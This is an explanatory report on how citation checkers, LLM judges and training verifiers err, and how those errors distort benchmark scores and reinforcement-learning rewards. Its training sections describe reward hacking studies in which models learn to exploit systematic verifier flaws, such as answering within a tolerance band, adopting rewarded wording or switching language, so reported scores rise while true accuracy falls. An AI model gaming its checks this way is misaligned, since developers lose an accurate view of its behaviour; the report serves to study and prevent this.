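
highest possible pass rate = (700 + 150) / 1,000 = 85%

A company that follows one reading of the rule will report a single number in this range, perhaps 78%. It may add a margin of error, but that margin covers only the chance variation in which citations it sampled. Checking 100,000 citations would shrink the margin almost to nothing but would not narrow the 15-point range. Narrowing the range requires a clearer rule, and people may still disagree about whether that rule is the right one.

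The choice of reading can also determine which of two systems scores higher. Suppose a second system has 740 citations out of 1,000 that pass on every reading and another 30 that pass only on some. Its pass rate ranges from 74% to 77%, which is higher than the first system's on the strictest reading and lower on the most lenient.

The reported reliability of programs that look for hallucinated references can depend on what counts as a hallucination. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) describes a test set of 2,526 references, some real and the rest with one of 14 kinds of error. In four of these kinds, the cited work is real but some details are wrong, such as the conference. If these references count as hallucinations, the best results come from a two-stage system in which the researchers' own program, bibtex-updater, decides the clear cases and a language model checks the rest.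 If flagging them counts as a false accusation, bibtex-updater alone does better. Neither program changed between the two rankings, and conferences haven't agreed on which definition to use.

Contested items also distort tests of the judges. People who label data usually have to choose one answer, even when they find two reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare this with letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. Suppose a panel of people and a language model all think a comment could reasonably be labelled either "toxic" or "not toxic". If they have to choose one, the people might give the commenter the benefit of the doubt and pick "not toxic", while the model picks "toxic" as the cautious answer. The test then records complete disagreement, even though they all see the comment in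 the same way. The test can also record agreement when a person who sees only one reasonable answer and a model that sees two happen to choose the same one.

The later version of that paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Picking the judge that agreed best with people's forced choices sometimes led to a poor one, which in the worst case performed 31% worse than the judge picked with the multiple-answer method. This comparison assumes that the multiple-answer ratings better reflect what people think, which seems reasonable for a question like toxicity.

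### Grading against imperfect labels

Testers compare a check's answers with reference labels, which can also be wrong. If the question has two possible answers and 90% of the labels are right, a perfect check scores 90%, because it disagrees with every wrong label.

An imperfect checker can score higher than that. Let a be the checker's true accuracy, b the accuracy of the labels, and w the share of items on which both are wrong. They agree when both are right, which happens on a + b − 1 + w of the items, and also when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. So

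measured accuracy = a + b − 1 + 2w.

| True accuracy of the checker | Overlap with the labels' errors | Measured accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | None | 90% |
| 90% | None | 80% |
| 90% | What chance would produce (w = 0.01) | 82% |
| 90% | Complete (w = 0.10) | 100% |

The checker in the last row makes every mistake that the labellers made, so it scores ten points higher than the perfect checker. This can happen when a model learns from data that the same people labelled, or when the labellers and the checker rely on the same incomplete database.

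In one small-scale example, an audit of HALLMARK's labels reclassified 27 supposedly hallucinated references in the main part of the test set as real papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of them as hallucinated, and Claude Opus 4.7 had flagged 8. Under the old labels, those errors would have counted as correct detections, and Sonnet would have benefited more than Opus because it made more of them.

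Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for wrong labels in data from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, which test whether a program can tell if a document supports a statement. They ran four language models on 1,749 examples and kept the cases where at least one model's answer differed from the label and three other models, used as judges, found no fault in that model's reasoning. Two people then reviewed each of the 344 remaining cases. The model was wrong in 68, the label was wrong in 117, and 159 were ambiguous. The mislabelled and ambiguous cases make up 16% of the 1,749 examples.

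Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples raised the score of OpenAI's o1 model from 72.7 to 85.4, although the model hadn't changed. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, gained less and fell from second place to fifth. Seo and colleagues suggest this is because the benchmarks differ in how they label ambiguous cases. MiniCheck matched the original labels on the ambiguous examples better than any other ranked model.

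However, the cleaned labels may favour some models too. People reviewed a label only if one of the four models had disagreed with it, so mistakes that all four shared with the original labellers remain. The corrections are also more likely to help models that reason as those four do. Seo and colleagues left the four out of the ranking for this reason, but other large models may reason similarly. The direction of MiniCheck's change is therefore less certain than the finding that label errors are common enough to affect a close ranking.

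### Dropping the undecided items

A check that can't decide every item leaves its user with three numbers: passes, fails and undecided items. If a items pass, f fail and u are undecided, reports often give the pass rate as

a / (a + f).

If *a* items pass, *f* fail and *u* are undecided, the true share of good items is between *a* / (*a* + *f* + *u*), if all the undecided items are bad, and (*a* + *u*) / (*a* + *f* + *u*), if they are all good. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the link checker urlhealth to correct its citations, Rao and colleagues classified 79.3% of its links as live and 20.2% as unknown. One could accurately report either that over 99% of the links with a verdict worked or that only 79% of all the links were known to work.

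Dropping undecided items does little harm if they resemble the others, but hard cases are often the bad ones. In Kim and colleagues' main test, bibtex-updater reached a verdict on 86% of references. Its results depend heavily on what happens to the other 14%:

| Treatment of undecided references | Hallucinated references caught | Real references flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as real | 82% | 5% |
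| Leave them out | 99% | 6% |
| Count them as hallucinated | about 99% | about 14% |

Kim and colleagues report the first two rows, and the third follows from their figures. The program left about 17% of the hallucinated references undecided but only about 9% of the real ones. A user who reads "detects 99% of hallucinated references" would probably not expect one in six to come back without a verdict. The 99% fairly describes the program's own verdicts if a librarian looks up every undecided reference, but if nobody does, the detection rate the user experiences will be closer to 82%.

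### Counting similar judges as independent

People tend to trust a verdict more when two judges agree on it. How much more they should trust it depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges each get 20 out of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong.

| How their mistakes overlap | Both right | Both wrong | They agree on | Right when they agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By chance | 64 | 4 | 68 | 94% |
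| Mostly | 75 | 15 | 90 | 83% |
| Completely | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |

The pair of judges that agrees most often provides the least confirmation. If both make exactly the same mistakes, asking the second adds nothing, but someone could truthfully report that they agreed every time.

The same applies to panels. A common formula for how many independent opinions n similar ones are worth is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

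where r is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cite a finding that nine leading language-model judges carried only about two effective votes. On this formula, that would need a correlation of about 0.44, which is plausible for models that learned from much of the same text. A majority of nine such judges is still better evidence than one judge, but not nearly as good as nine separate opinions.

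Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a case where two judges from different companies both favoured the wrong model. Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 4 31B graded answers by two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate according to the key, but one judge put Qwen ahead by 12.7 points and the other by 11.5, and both confidence intervals excluded a tie. Someone without the answer key would have seen two judges agree on the wrong model, with a large gap and narrow margins of error.

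### What lies behind CiteAudit's 97%

The published results for CiteAudit, a citation-checking tool, have most of these problems. Shi, Sun and colleagues built both the tool and a benchmark for testing it (*CiteAudit*, 2026). The tool searches the web and Google Scholar for a cited work, and a language model judges whether any result matches. One part of the benchmark contains 3,586 real references and 2,500 fakes made by altering the titles, authors or other details of real references. The other contains 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones collected from actual papers.

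The tool did slightly better on real citations than on generated ones, even though its score was lower on the real-world part (90%) than on the generated part (97%). It caught every faulty reference in both parts. It wrongly flagged 100 of the 2,889 correct references in the real-world part (3.5%) and 167 of the 3,586 in the generated part (4.7%).

The fall from 97% to 90% comes from the choice of measure. Both figures are F1 scores. If TP is the number of faulty references caught, FP the number of correct ones flagged and FN the number of faulty ones missed,

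F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The tool's F1 is 5,000 / 5,167, or 0.968, on the generated part and 934 / 1,034, or 0.903, on the real-world part. The real-world score is lower because only 14% of the references there are faulty, against 41% in the generated part, so each false alarm lowers F1 more. If 41% of the real-world references had been faulty, the same error rates would have given an F1 of about 0.98. The tool's plain accuracy is about 97% on both parts. The paper isn't entirely consistent, since a table of variations on the tool gives the full version an F1 of 0.925 on the same real-world data.

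The researchers assigned the reference labels themselves. For each citation, a web-search model retrieved possible evidence. At least two of the researchers then searched scholarly databases, publishers' sites and Google Scholar, and compared the citation with what they found. They labelled it real only if they could identify the work and its main details matched. When they disagreed, they examined the citation together, and they excluded it if they still couldn't agree. This careful process is better than relying on one person or one model, but it also affects what the 97% means in three ways.

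The labels follow the researchers' own definition, under which a real paper with the wrong venue can count as a hallucination. The tool's makers designed it for the same definition. An editor with a narrower definition would regard many of the "correct" flags as false alarms. Under one such definition, only a handful of 225 author errors in computing-education papers counted as hallucinations.

The labellers and the tool both searched the web and Google Scholar. If a real report appears in neither, both label it hallucinated, and the shared mistake raises the tool's score. Nobody knows how often this happened. It should be rare for machine learning papers and more common for work that databases often lack.

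The researchers also made the test easier than ordinary use by leaving out the citations they couldn't agree on, because an editor will come across such citations and need a verdict. Their account of the labelling doesn't include how many they removed, so a reader can't calculate the range of possible reliability with those citations included.

The perfect detection rate is doubtful for a separate reason. The generated fakes include 500 with errors only in details such as the venue, year or DOI. But in the prompt they print, Shi and colleagues tell their judge to accept a reference if the title and authors match, with some allowance for differences in venue and year, and the citation details in the prompt don't include a DOI. A judge that followed this prompt should have accepted a reference whose only fault was an invented DOI. The tested judge may have used stricter rules, such as the formula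 elsewhere in the paper that requires every field to match, or the tested system may have differed from the printed prompt in other ways. Until someone reruns the test, the 100% detection rate deserves less confidence than the false-alarm rate.

Other tools' results varied much more between parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 was 96.5% accurate on the generated part, where it flagged no correct references. On the real-world part, it flagged nearly half of the correct references, and its accuracy fell to 55.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 44% on the generated part to 74% on the real-world part. Among the eight systems, GPT-5.2 fell from second to seventh in accuracy, and Claude rose from last to fourth.

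Shi and colleagues argue that the generated cases are realistic because GPTZero, a commercial checker, caught 72.4% of the fakes in both parts. But that test leaves out correct references, where GPTZero's false alarms rose from 18% in one part to 47% in the other, so the two parts are not equally hard.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can make an estimate worse if the sensitivity and specificity were measured on different data. On the real-world part, GPT-5.2 accepted 48% of all references as real, when the true share was 86%. Correcting that figure with the sensitivity (1.00) and specificity (0.91) from the generated part would lower it to 43%.

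### When an arbitrary rule is good enough

The judgment behind a check may not matter if the aim is to compare systems or follow a trend. A library might test its links every January and count a link as dead if the server takes more than 20 seconds to reply. A limit of 10 or 30 seconds would have been just as reasonable, but the library can still find out whether its links are getting worse, as long as it keeps the same limit. Many useful statistics rest on similarly arbitrary rules.

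The formula for the observed pass rate explains why this works. If a check has the same sensitivity and specificity for two systems, the term for mistaken passes largely cancels when one pass rate is subtracted from the other, leaving

observed gap = J × true gap.

As long as J is above zero, the better system gets the higher score, even if the scores themselves are wrong. With Se = 0.98 and Sp = 0.60, a true gap of 10 points appears as 5.8.

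There is good evidence that model rankings can stay stable even when error rates change. Kim and colleagues gave four models four versions of a prompt for detecting hallucinated references. The wording changed a single model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.90 between prompts. Someone choosing among those models could have used any of the prompts, though the test covered only 150 references. Rankings in the TREC citation test also agreed, despite many disputed verdicts.

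The argument fails when the check's error rates differ between the systems. Suppose system A gets 80% of its citations right and system B gets 75%, and the check accepts 95% of right citations from both. It catches 90% of A's mistakes, which are blunt, such as wrong dates, but only 60% of B's, which are subtle, such as missing qualifications. The check then accepts 78% of A's citations and about 81% of B's, so B scores higher even though A is more accurate.

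A's pass rate = 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 78%

B's pass rate = 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 81%

The worse system now has the higher score, even though the same check graded both under the same rule.

In Fiedler's biology test, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, so it could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from the wrong ones. The other judge's J was 0.53 on Qwen's answers and 0.18 on Gemma 3's. Applying one Rogan–Gladen correction to both models divides the observed gap by J, which widened Qwen's false lead from 12.7 points to 33. A correction that used labelled answers from each model separately put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 5.

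Such differences may be common when a language model does the checking. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key whose specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects, fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model writing the answers got stronger. At 0.17 it accepts 83% of wrong answers, so stronger models would get credit for more of their mistakes. Error rates can also depend on the age of the sources. In Kim and colleagues' main test, where the real references are mostly from 2021 to 2023, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of them as invented. It wrongly flagged 76% of real references from 2024 and 2025. A writing assistant that cites recent research would therefore seem to invent more references than one that cites older work.

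A rough rule follows from the same formula. If the check's sensitivity and specificity each differ by no more than 5 points between two systems, the difference can shift the observed gap by at most 5 points. Apart from sampling error, an observed lead of 15 points would then identify the better system, but a lead of 3 points might not. In Fiedler's test on mathematics questions, the true gap between the two models was only 0.3 points, but both judges put Qwen ahead by about 4 points, with intervals that excluded a tie. The measured difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, so testing for one would not have given a clear warning.

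Comparisons over time can also mislead, because a check can change even when its rule doesn't. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the same references in May and September 2026, through an outside service, and its rate of false alarms rose from 7% to 15%. They attribute such shifts to changes in the hosted models. A publisher who had used it to monitor submissions over those months could have seen the number of flags double while authors' habits stayed the same. Ordinary code that runs on the publisher's own computer doesn't change in this way, although the catalogues and websites it consults still can.

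## What happens when such a check becomes a training reward?

A check whose error rates differ between two finished systems can rank them in the wrong order. If a developer uses the same check as a training reward, the check's errors also change how the model behaves.

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which repeats four steps on thousands of problems:

1. The model writes several answers to one problem, for example eight.
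2. A verifier gives each answer a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), measures the comparison in standard deviations:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

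If three of the eight answers pass, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each passing answer has an advantage of 1.29 and each failing answer has an advantage of −0.77. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Suppose one of the five rejected answers was right but ended with a full stop that the verifier couldn't parse. On a benchmark, the mistake lowers the score by one mark, but in training it makes the model slightly less likely to write that answer again. Training also reinforces a wrong answer that passes as strongly as it reinforces a right one. The developer may not notice either problem, because the reward rises whether the model is getting better at the task or only at passing the check.

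### Random errors and the factor J

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi give a simple formula for the effect of random errors. A right answer earns 1 unless the verifier wrongly rejects it, and a wrong answer earns 0 unless the verifier wrongly accepts it. On average, therefore:

reward for a right answer = 1 − false negative rate

reward for a wrong answer = false positive rate

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

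J, the gap between the expected rewards for right and wrong answers, is the same Youden's J that appears in the Rogan–Gladen correction. Only this gap affects learning, because subtracting the group average removes any reward common to right and wrong answers. With a perfect verifier the gap is 1, so random errors multiply the learning signal by J.

The survey reports error rates from a study by Cai and colleagues for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

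| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | Average reward, right answer | Average reward, wrong answer | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 | 0 | about 0.90 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.838 | 0.336 | about 0.50 |

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which training raises accuracy if J is positive, leaves it unchanged if J is zero and lowers it if J is negative. In this model, when J is positive, the checker's errors affect how fast the system learns but not its final accuracy. On this theory, training would take about 12% more steps with the rule checker than with a perfect verifier, and about twice as many with the language model as the checker.

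They tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Python problems with some verdicts reversed at random. The model solved 12.8% of new problems before training. After training, it solved 20.8% with correct verdicts, 18.6% at J = 0.7, 13.4% at J = 0 and 0.16% at J = −0.1. This is good evidence that the sign of J matters. But training stopped after two passes through the data, so the results don't show whether the noisier runs would have caught up with the run on correct verdicts if training had continued.

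Other work suggests that more training may not make up for random errors. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added random errors and then gave the models more attempts at each problem, but the gap in accuracy persisted. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) contains a proof that random errors lead to a strictly worse final model. Gupta and Joshi think these results are compatible with Rad and colleagues' prediction, because that prediction assumes training without a KL penalty, a common term that pulls the model back towards its original version. With the penalty, a weaker learning signal moves the model less far from that version, so it settles at a lower accuracy however long training lasts. This doesn't clearly account for the persistent gap in the first study, whose abstract doesn't mention a penalty.

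The studies also disagree about which kind of error is worse. At J = 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model reached 16.0% with a verifier that only made false rejections and 14.6% with one that only made false acceptances. The compute study found that false rejections did more harm on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The difference may arise because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, which strengthens the signal when nearly all the rewards are the same. A model that gets few answers right, like the one on the Python problems, produces groups that are nearly all fails. A false acceptance in such a group is one of the few passes, so it gets a stronger signal, while a false rejection only adds another fail. When a model gets most answers right, false rejections get the stronger signal instead. Testing this would require running the same experiment on easy and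 hard problems.

### When errors depend on the answer

The formula assumes that all correct answers are equally likely to be rejected and all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted. Errors from a hidden judgment rarely fit that assumption. If a designer chooses a tolerance of 10%, the verifier accepts every answer that is 5% off and rejects every answer that is 20% off. Researchers call an error systematic if it depends on the question or on features of the answer other than whether it is right.

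A model can learn to exploit an error that its verifier makes consistently. Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers that have a certain feature, and 5% of a model's wrong answers have it. J starts at 0.95, so the formula predicts almost no harm. But these answers get the same reward as right ones, so training can make them more common. If their share of wrong answers rises to 90%, J falls to 0.10, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

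In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic verifier errors. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check the answer exactly, and made the verifier err in different ways. Each model then answered each of 500 new questions 16 times.

| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
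| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers not in that format | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain wording (milder case) | 64.3% | 54.3% |
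| Accepts any answer with a certain wording (worse case) | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false acceptances did by far the most damage. With the 10% tolerance, the models quickly learned to get within 10% of the right answer. By about step 50 of 500, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so nearly all the answers in a group earned the same reward and learning stalled. Random errors also did harm. OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its right answers.

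The initial error rate did not reliably predict the outcome. Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance band so that the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it produced worse models, probably because it rewarded them for consistently guessing too high or too low. With the wording errors, the outcome depended largely on whether answers with the rewarded wording tended to be better or worse than the model's other answers. Accuracy levelled off if they were better and collapsed if they were worse and already common.

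The same pattern appeared in three repeats with different random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters. But all the experiments used one arithmetic task, and the researchers designed the errors by hand. Real verifiers probably make several kinds of error at once.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, used a less artificial set of flaws. Their models explained why a security policy allowed or blocked a request, and an exact program scored whether the reasons they gave were the ones that determined the decision. Training on that exact score raised it from 0.73 to 0.87. Training on a more generous check, of a kind researchers often use, produced a higher reported score of 0.94, but the exact score fell to 0.67.

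Another of their verifiers checked only whether the model stated the right decision. Soon after training began, nearly every answer passed, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. Random errors weakened learning, but flaws that still ranked better explanations above worse ones did no harm. The generous check lowered the exact score in all ten replication runs, though by very different amounts. The experiments used only small models and one kind of task.

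A verifier that is more accurate on a fixed set of answers can be worse to train against. Huang and colleagues saw this with a trained verifier that recovered many right answers the rules had rejected. According to the survey, the reward in one of their runs diverged from true accuracy at about step 450.

### Rejecting right answers in an unexpected form

False rejections usually do milder harm because they don't reward bad work. But they do teach the model to avoid some forms of a right answer, such as those with the stray punctuation in Xin's audit. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues' verifier rejected every right answer in English. J started close to 0, so the formula predicted almost no learning. But because the error was systematic, Qwen was able to avoid it by switching to Chinese, and it then got better at arithmetic.

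*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how common false rejections are on real problems. The team had two language models regrade 226,000 answers that a widely used rule checker had rejected. Both models judged 87,000 of the answers, or 38.5%, to be right. The team reviewed 200 of these by hand and found only one mistake. The main causes of the false rejections were ordinary words in the answer or the key, formatting, and differences in notation.

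The 38.5% is a share of only the responses that the checker rejected, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of the model's responses. The team collected four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems, so the false rejections were probably less than a tenth of all answers.

A checker that rejects correct answers wastes training. Early in one run, the checker found no correct answer in the group for 50% of problems, while the language models judging the answers found none for only 35%. The difference is 15% of problems that the model could have learned from but didn't.

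To correct the rewards, Xu and colleagues had a small language model recheck each rejected answer. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 51.82 to 54.46.

| Test | Rule checker alone | With rejected answers reread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% |
| MATH | 72.40% | 73.40% |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% |
| Olympiad | 31.65% | 32.40% |
| Average | 51.82% | 54.46% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a test the team built from questions whose answers are hard to check. Without that test, the averages are 49.5 and 49.7. The repair clearly helps on such questions, but there is little sign that it made this model better at mathematics in general. The true gain could be somewhat larger, because the same rule checker graded the other three tests and may have rejected correct answers on those too.

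A developer could avoid false rejections by training only on problems with simple numerical answers. Xu and colleagues trained a model on a collection of such problems, and it scored 53% on HardVerify-Math, lower than the model trained on harder-to-check problems with the faulty checker.

With software tests, passes are usually the unreliable results. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 26% of the programs that passed the public tests on two coding benchmarks were wrong, as were about 65% on a third. They therefore trained models only to avoid answers that failed, and never rewarded a pass directly. Across five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B solved an average of 52.9% of problems within 16 attempts, compared with 48.9% under ordinary GRPO.

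### Why the studies seem to disagree

Some researchers have concluded that RLVR tolerates very poor rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed on a random 40% of questions. The model still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% when trained with correct rewards. J was 0.2, so this fits the prediction of slower learning. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 50% of questions, J was 0 and the model didn't learn.

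*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) is also reassuring about some natural errors. It used real software tests that accept some wrong programs. According to the survey, these tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but barely affected accuracy on new problems, and the false passes didn't become more common during training. However, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could have identified in advance.

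Zhu and Kang (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They re-examined an earlier study in which a model trained on entirely wrong answer keys did almost as well as one trained on correct keys. At least 16% of the "wrong" keys turned out to be right. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checker failed to recognise an equivalent expression. The earlier evidence that training tolerates bad checking therefore depended partly on correct answers that had been mislabelled as wrong.

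After Zhu and Kang removed the right answers, a model trained on the remaining keys scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean data. It did about as well when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Zhu and Kang also studied human mistakes. They corrected 62% of a sample of 600 database questions, and models trained on the uncorrected version were 5% to 12% less accurate.

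The type of error explains most of this disagreement. Randomly reversed rewards push a model in different directions, so their effects largely cancel out. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys came from a model's own mistakes, so they pushed it towards errors it was already inclined to make. The faulty software tests did little overall damage because the model didn't learn to produce more of the programs they wrongly accepted. In Egashira and colleagues' worst cases, the model did learn to do this.

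Some results still don't fit. When Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of rewards for Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy collapsed, although J was 0.4. Another study in the survey found that randomly reversing whole groups of rewards up to 15% of the time did little harm, but randomly reversing 10% of individual rewards caused a loss of 3 to 4.7 points.

### Thin evidence

Gupta and Joshi's main conclusion is that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and repeat the error. The experiments above support this, but their survey takes its distinction between random and systematic errors from a single controlled study by Egashira and colleagues. Of the 46 surveyed studies that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. Few of the trained models have more than 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks are mathematical, and several important results come from a single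 training run.

The reliance on Qwen matters because one Qwen model improved by 21 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 29 points with correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but memorisation is one possibility. The Qwen model could complete 55% of MATH-500 problems from memory when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model could complete 4%. A rising score on that test is therefore weak evidence that a verifier works well.

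The survey found no training studies of verifiers for agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. For agents, the evidence comes only from audits of the graders.

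## How can a check be designed and reported so that its judgments show?

According to Gupta and Joshi, several kinds of verifier error are easier to remove at their source than to correct during training. The source is often a rule that nobody wrote down. Designers can find these unwritten rules early by having people apply the check by hand before automating it.

### From a question to a program

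Suppose a publisher wants to check the citations in AI-written reports. Its staff could work in this order:

1. State the question that the verdict should answer. "Is the citation valid?" is too vague, because it could be about the link, the work or the claim. "Does the cited page state everything in the sentence that cites it?" is a question that a reader can answer.
2. Write the specification, with an example of a pass, a fail and an undecided case. It might allow simple arithmetic but fail a sentence that drops the word "may".
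3. Have two people apply it separately to the same sample. If they would disagree on 5% of all citations, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one such case.
4. Sort their disagreements by cause. One person may have missed a paragraph, the rule may not cover photo captions, or they may read the rule in the same way and still disagree about what a page implies.
5. Revise. A missed paragraph needs no new rule, and a gap needs another sentence in the specification. For a real disagreement, the publisher has to pick a side openly or make the case undecided. The two people then repeat step 3 on new citations, because they remember the old ones.
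6. Automate the check, and compare its verdicts with human labels on citations that nobody used in the earlier steps.

According to Anthropic's guide, the revision is finished when two domain experts would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict. The task description should also make clear everything the grader checks. If a task asks for a script without naming a folder, and the tests check one particular folder, a competent agent can fail by saving the script somewhere else.

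Agreement between experts means little unless they work independently. In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) criticise crime laboratories where the second examiner knows the first one's conclusion, because this tends to reinforce mistakes instead of catching them. Even independent experts can share an assumption that the specification leaves out. When experts disagree, Anthropic's advice to refine the task works if the wording is ambiguous, but not if the item itself is contested.

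Some published projects have followed parts of this procedure. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents hold back when they shouldn't act. Its developers reviewed their language-model judge's verdicts in three rounds, revising its rules as they went. For example, the judge had failed to count an agent as abstaining when it blocked the problematic step but completed the safe parts of a task. Three people then labelled 200 responses and agreed unanimously on 91.5%. The judge differed from the majority on only four. However, the developers revised the rules while looking at the judge's output, so the rules may have moved towards what the judge already did.

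*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) guards against this better. Two people labelled 60 items without seeing any judge's verdicts, and they labelled half of the items only after the researchers had finalized the judge's instructions. A judge needed a kappa of at least 0.70 and at most 15% false positives on each half, and two models qualified. Each half has only 30 items, so a judge that calls 15 of them lies can be wrong about two but not three. The 15% limit applies to the share of the judge's "lie" labels that people rejected. A reader who assumed the usual definition, the share of honest items that the judge flagged, would misread it.

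A more accurate program can't fix a bad specification. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a strong judge scored a model's medical answers against a rubric during training. Judges without the rubric still preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78% of prompts.

### Undecided verdicts

A check with an explicit "undecided" verdict makes fewer guesses but leaves some cases unjudged. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, measured this loss of coverage for small language models that judged factual answers without an answer key. If a judge was unsure, it searched the web and tried again, and if it was still unsure, it gave no verdict. The researchers used half of the questions to set the cut-offs, aiming to keep the error rate among the verdicts below a chosen limit. On the other half, the average error rate stayed within the limit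 in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set.

The table shows how many answers one judge, Qwen3-14B, decided when it graded Qwen3-8B on an easier and a harder set of questions.

| Error limit | Coverage, TriviaQA | Coverage, HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 21% | 2% |
| 10% | 78% | 26% |
| 15% | 98% | 64% |
| 20% | 100% | 86% |

On the harder questions, halving the limit from 20% to 10% leaves about three quarters of the answers without a verdict. The limits also held on two of the question sets when the researchers repeated the web searches three months later. But another language model made the reference labels by comparing answers with a key, so the guarantee covers agreement with that model.

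Anthropic suggests letting a language-model judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, but merely offering this option may not help. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), the two raters that came closest to the physicians never abstained, so their mistakes came with no warning. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) added an "N/A" option to a test of judges that grade answers about images, and two of the judges used it on nearly half of the items in one category. The study reports this share separately from the scores, so readers can see how much the scores leave out.

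When a check reaches no verdict, it should also report why. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that people rating whether a chatbot recovers from its errors answered "N/A" in 29 of 125 sampled ratings, mostly because the chatbot had made no errors. A citation checker should similarly report whether it couldn't open the page or its rule didn't settle the case.

### Several named verdicts

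A program can report separately whether a cited page opened, whether it is the intended work and whether it supports the claim, instead of just calling the citation "valid". Anthropic recommends grading each dimension with its own judge. Separate judges require more model calls, and combining their verdicts compounds their mistakes. If three sub-checks are each right 95% of the time and err independently, all three are right on only 86% of citations.

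When a check combines several decisions into one label, the final label needs its own test, because most of the decisions can be right while the label is wrong. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses judges that make several decisions about each response, so it had four people and two AI models check the final labels.

### Rewrites with known verdicts

Labelling real outputs is slow. Metamorphic testing, which Xin used on answer checkers, avoids much of that work by changing an item in a way that has a known effect on the correct verdict. Suppose a source supports the claim "The bridge opened in 1998". If a tester rewrites the claim as "It was in 1998 that the bridge opened", the verdict should stay the same. If the tester changes the year to 1989, the claim should fail. A program can produce thousands of such pairs.

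How a score should respond to a change in the text depends on the scorer's specification. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, point out that adding relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for concision but can raise its score for coverage. They had an AI agent read the specification of each of five scorers and design tests to suit it. One test adds a sneering sentence without profanity to a neutral text and checks that the toxicity score does not fall.

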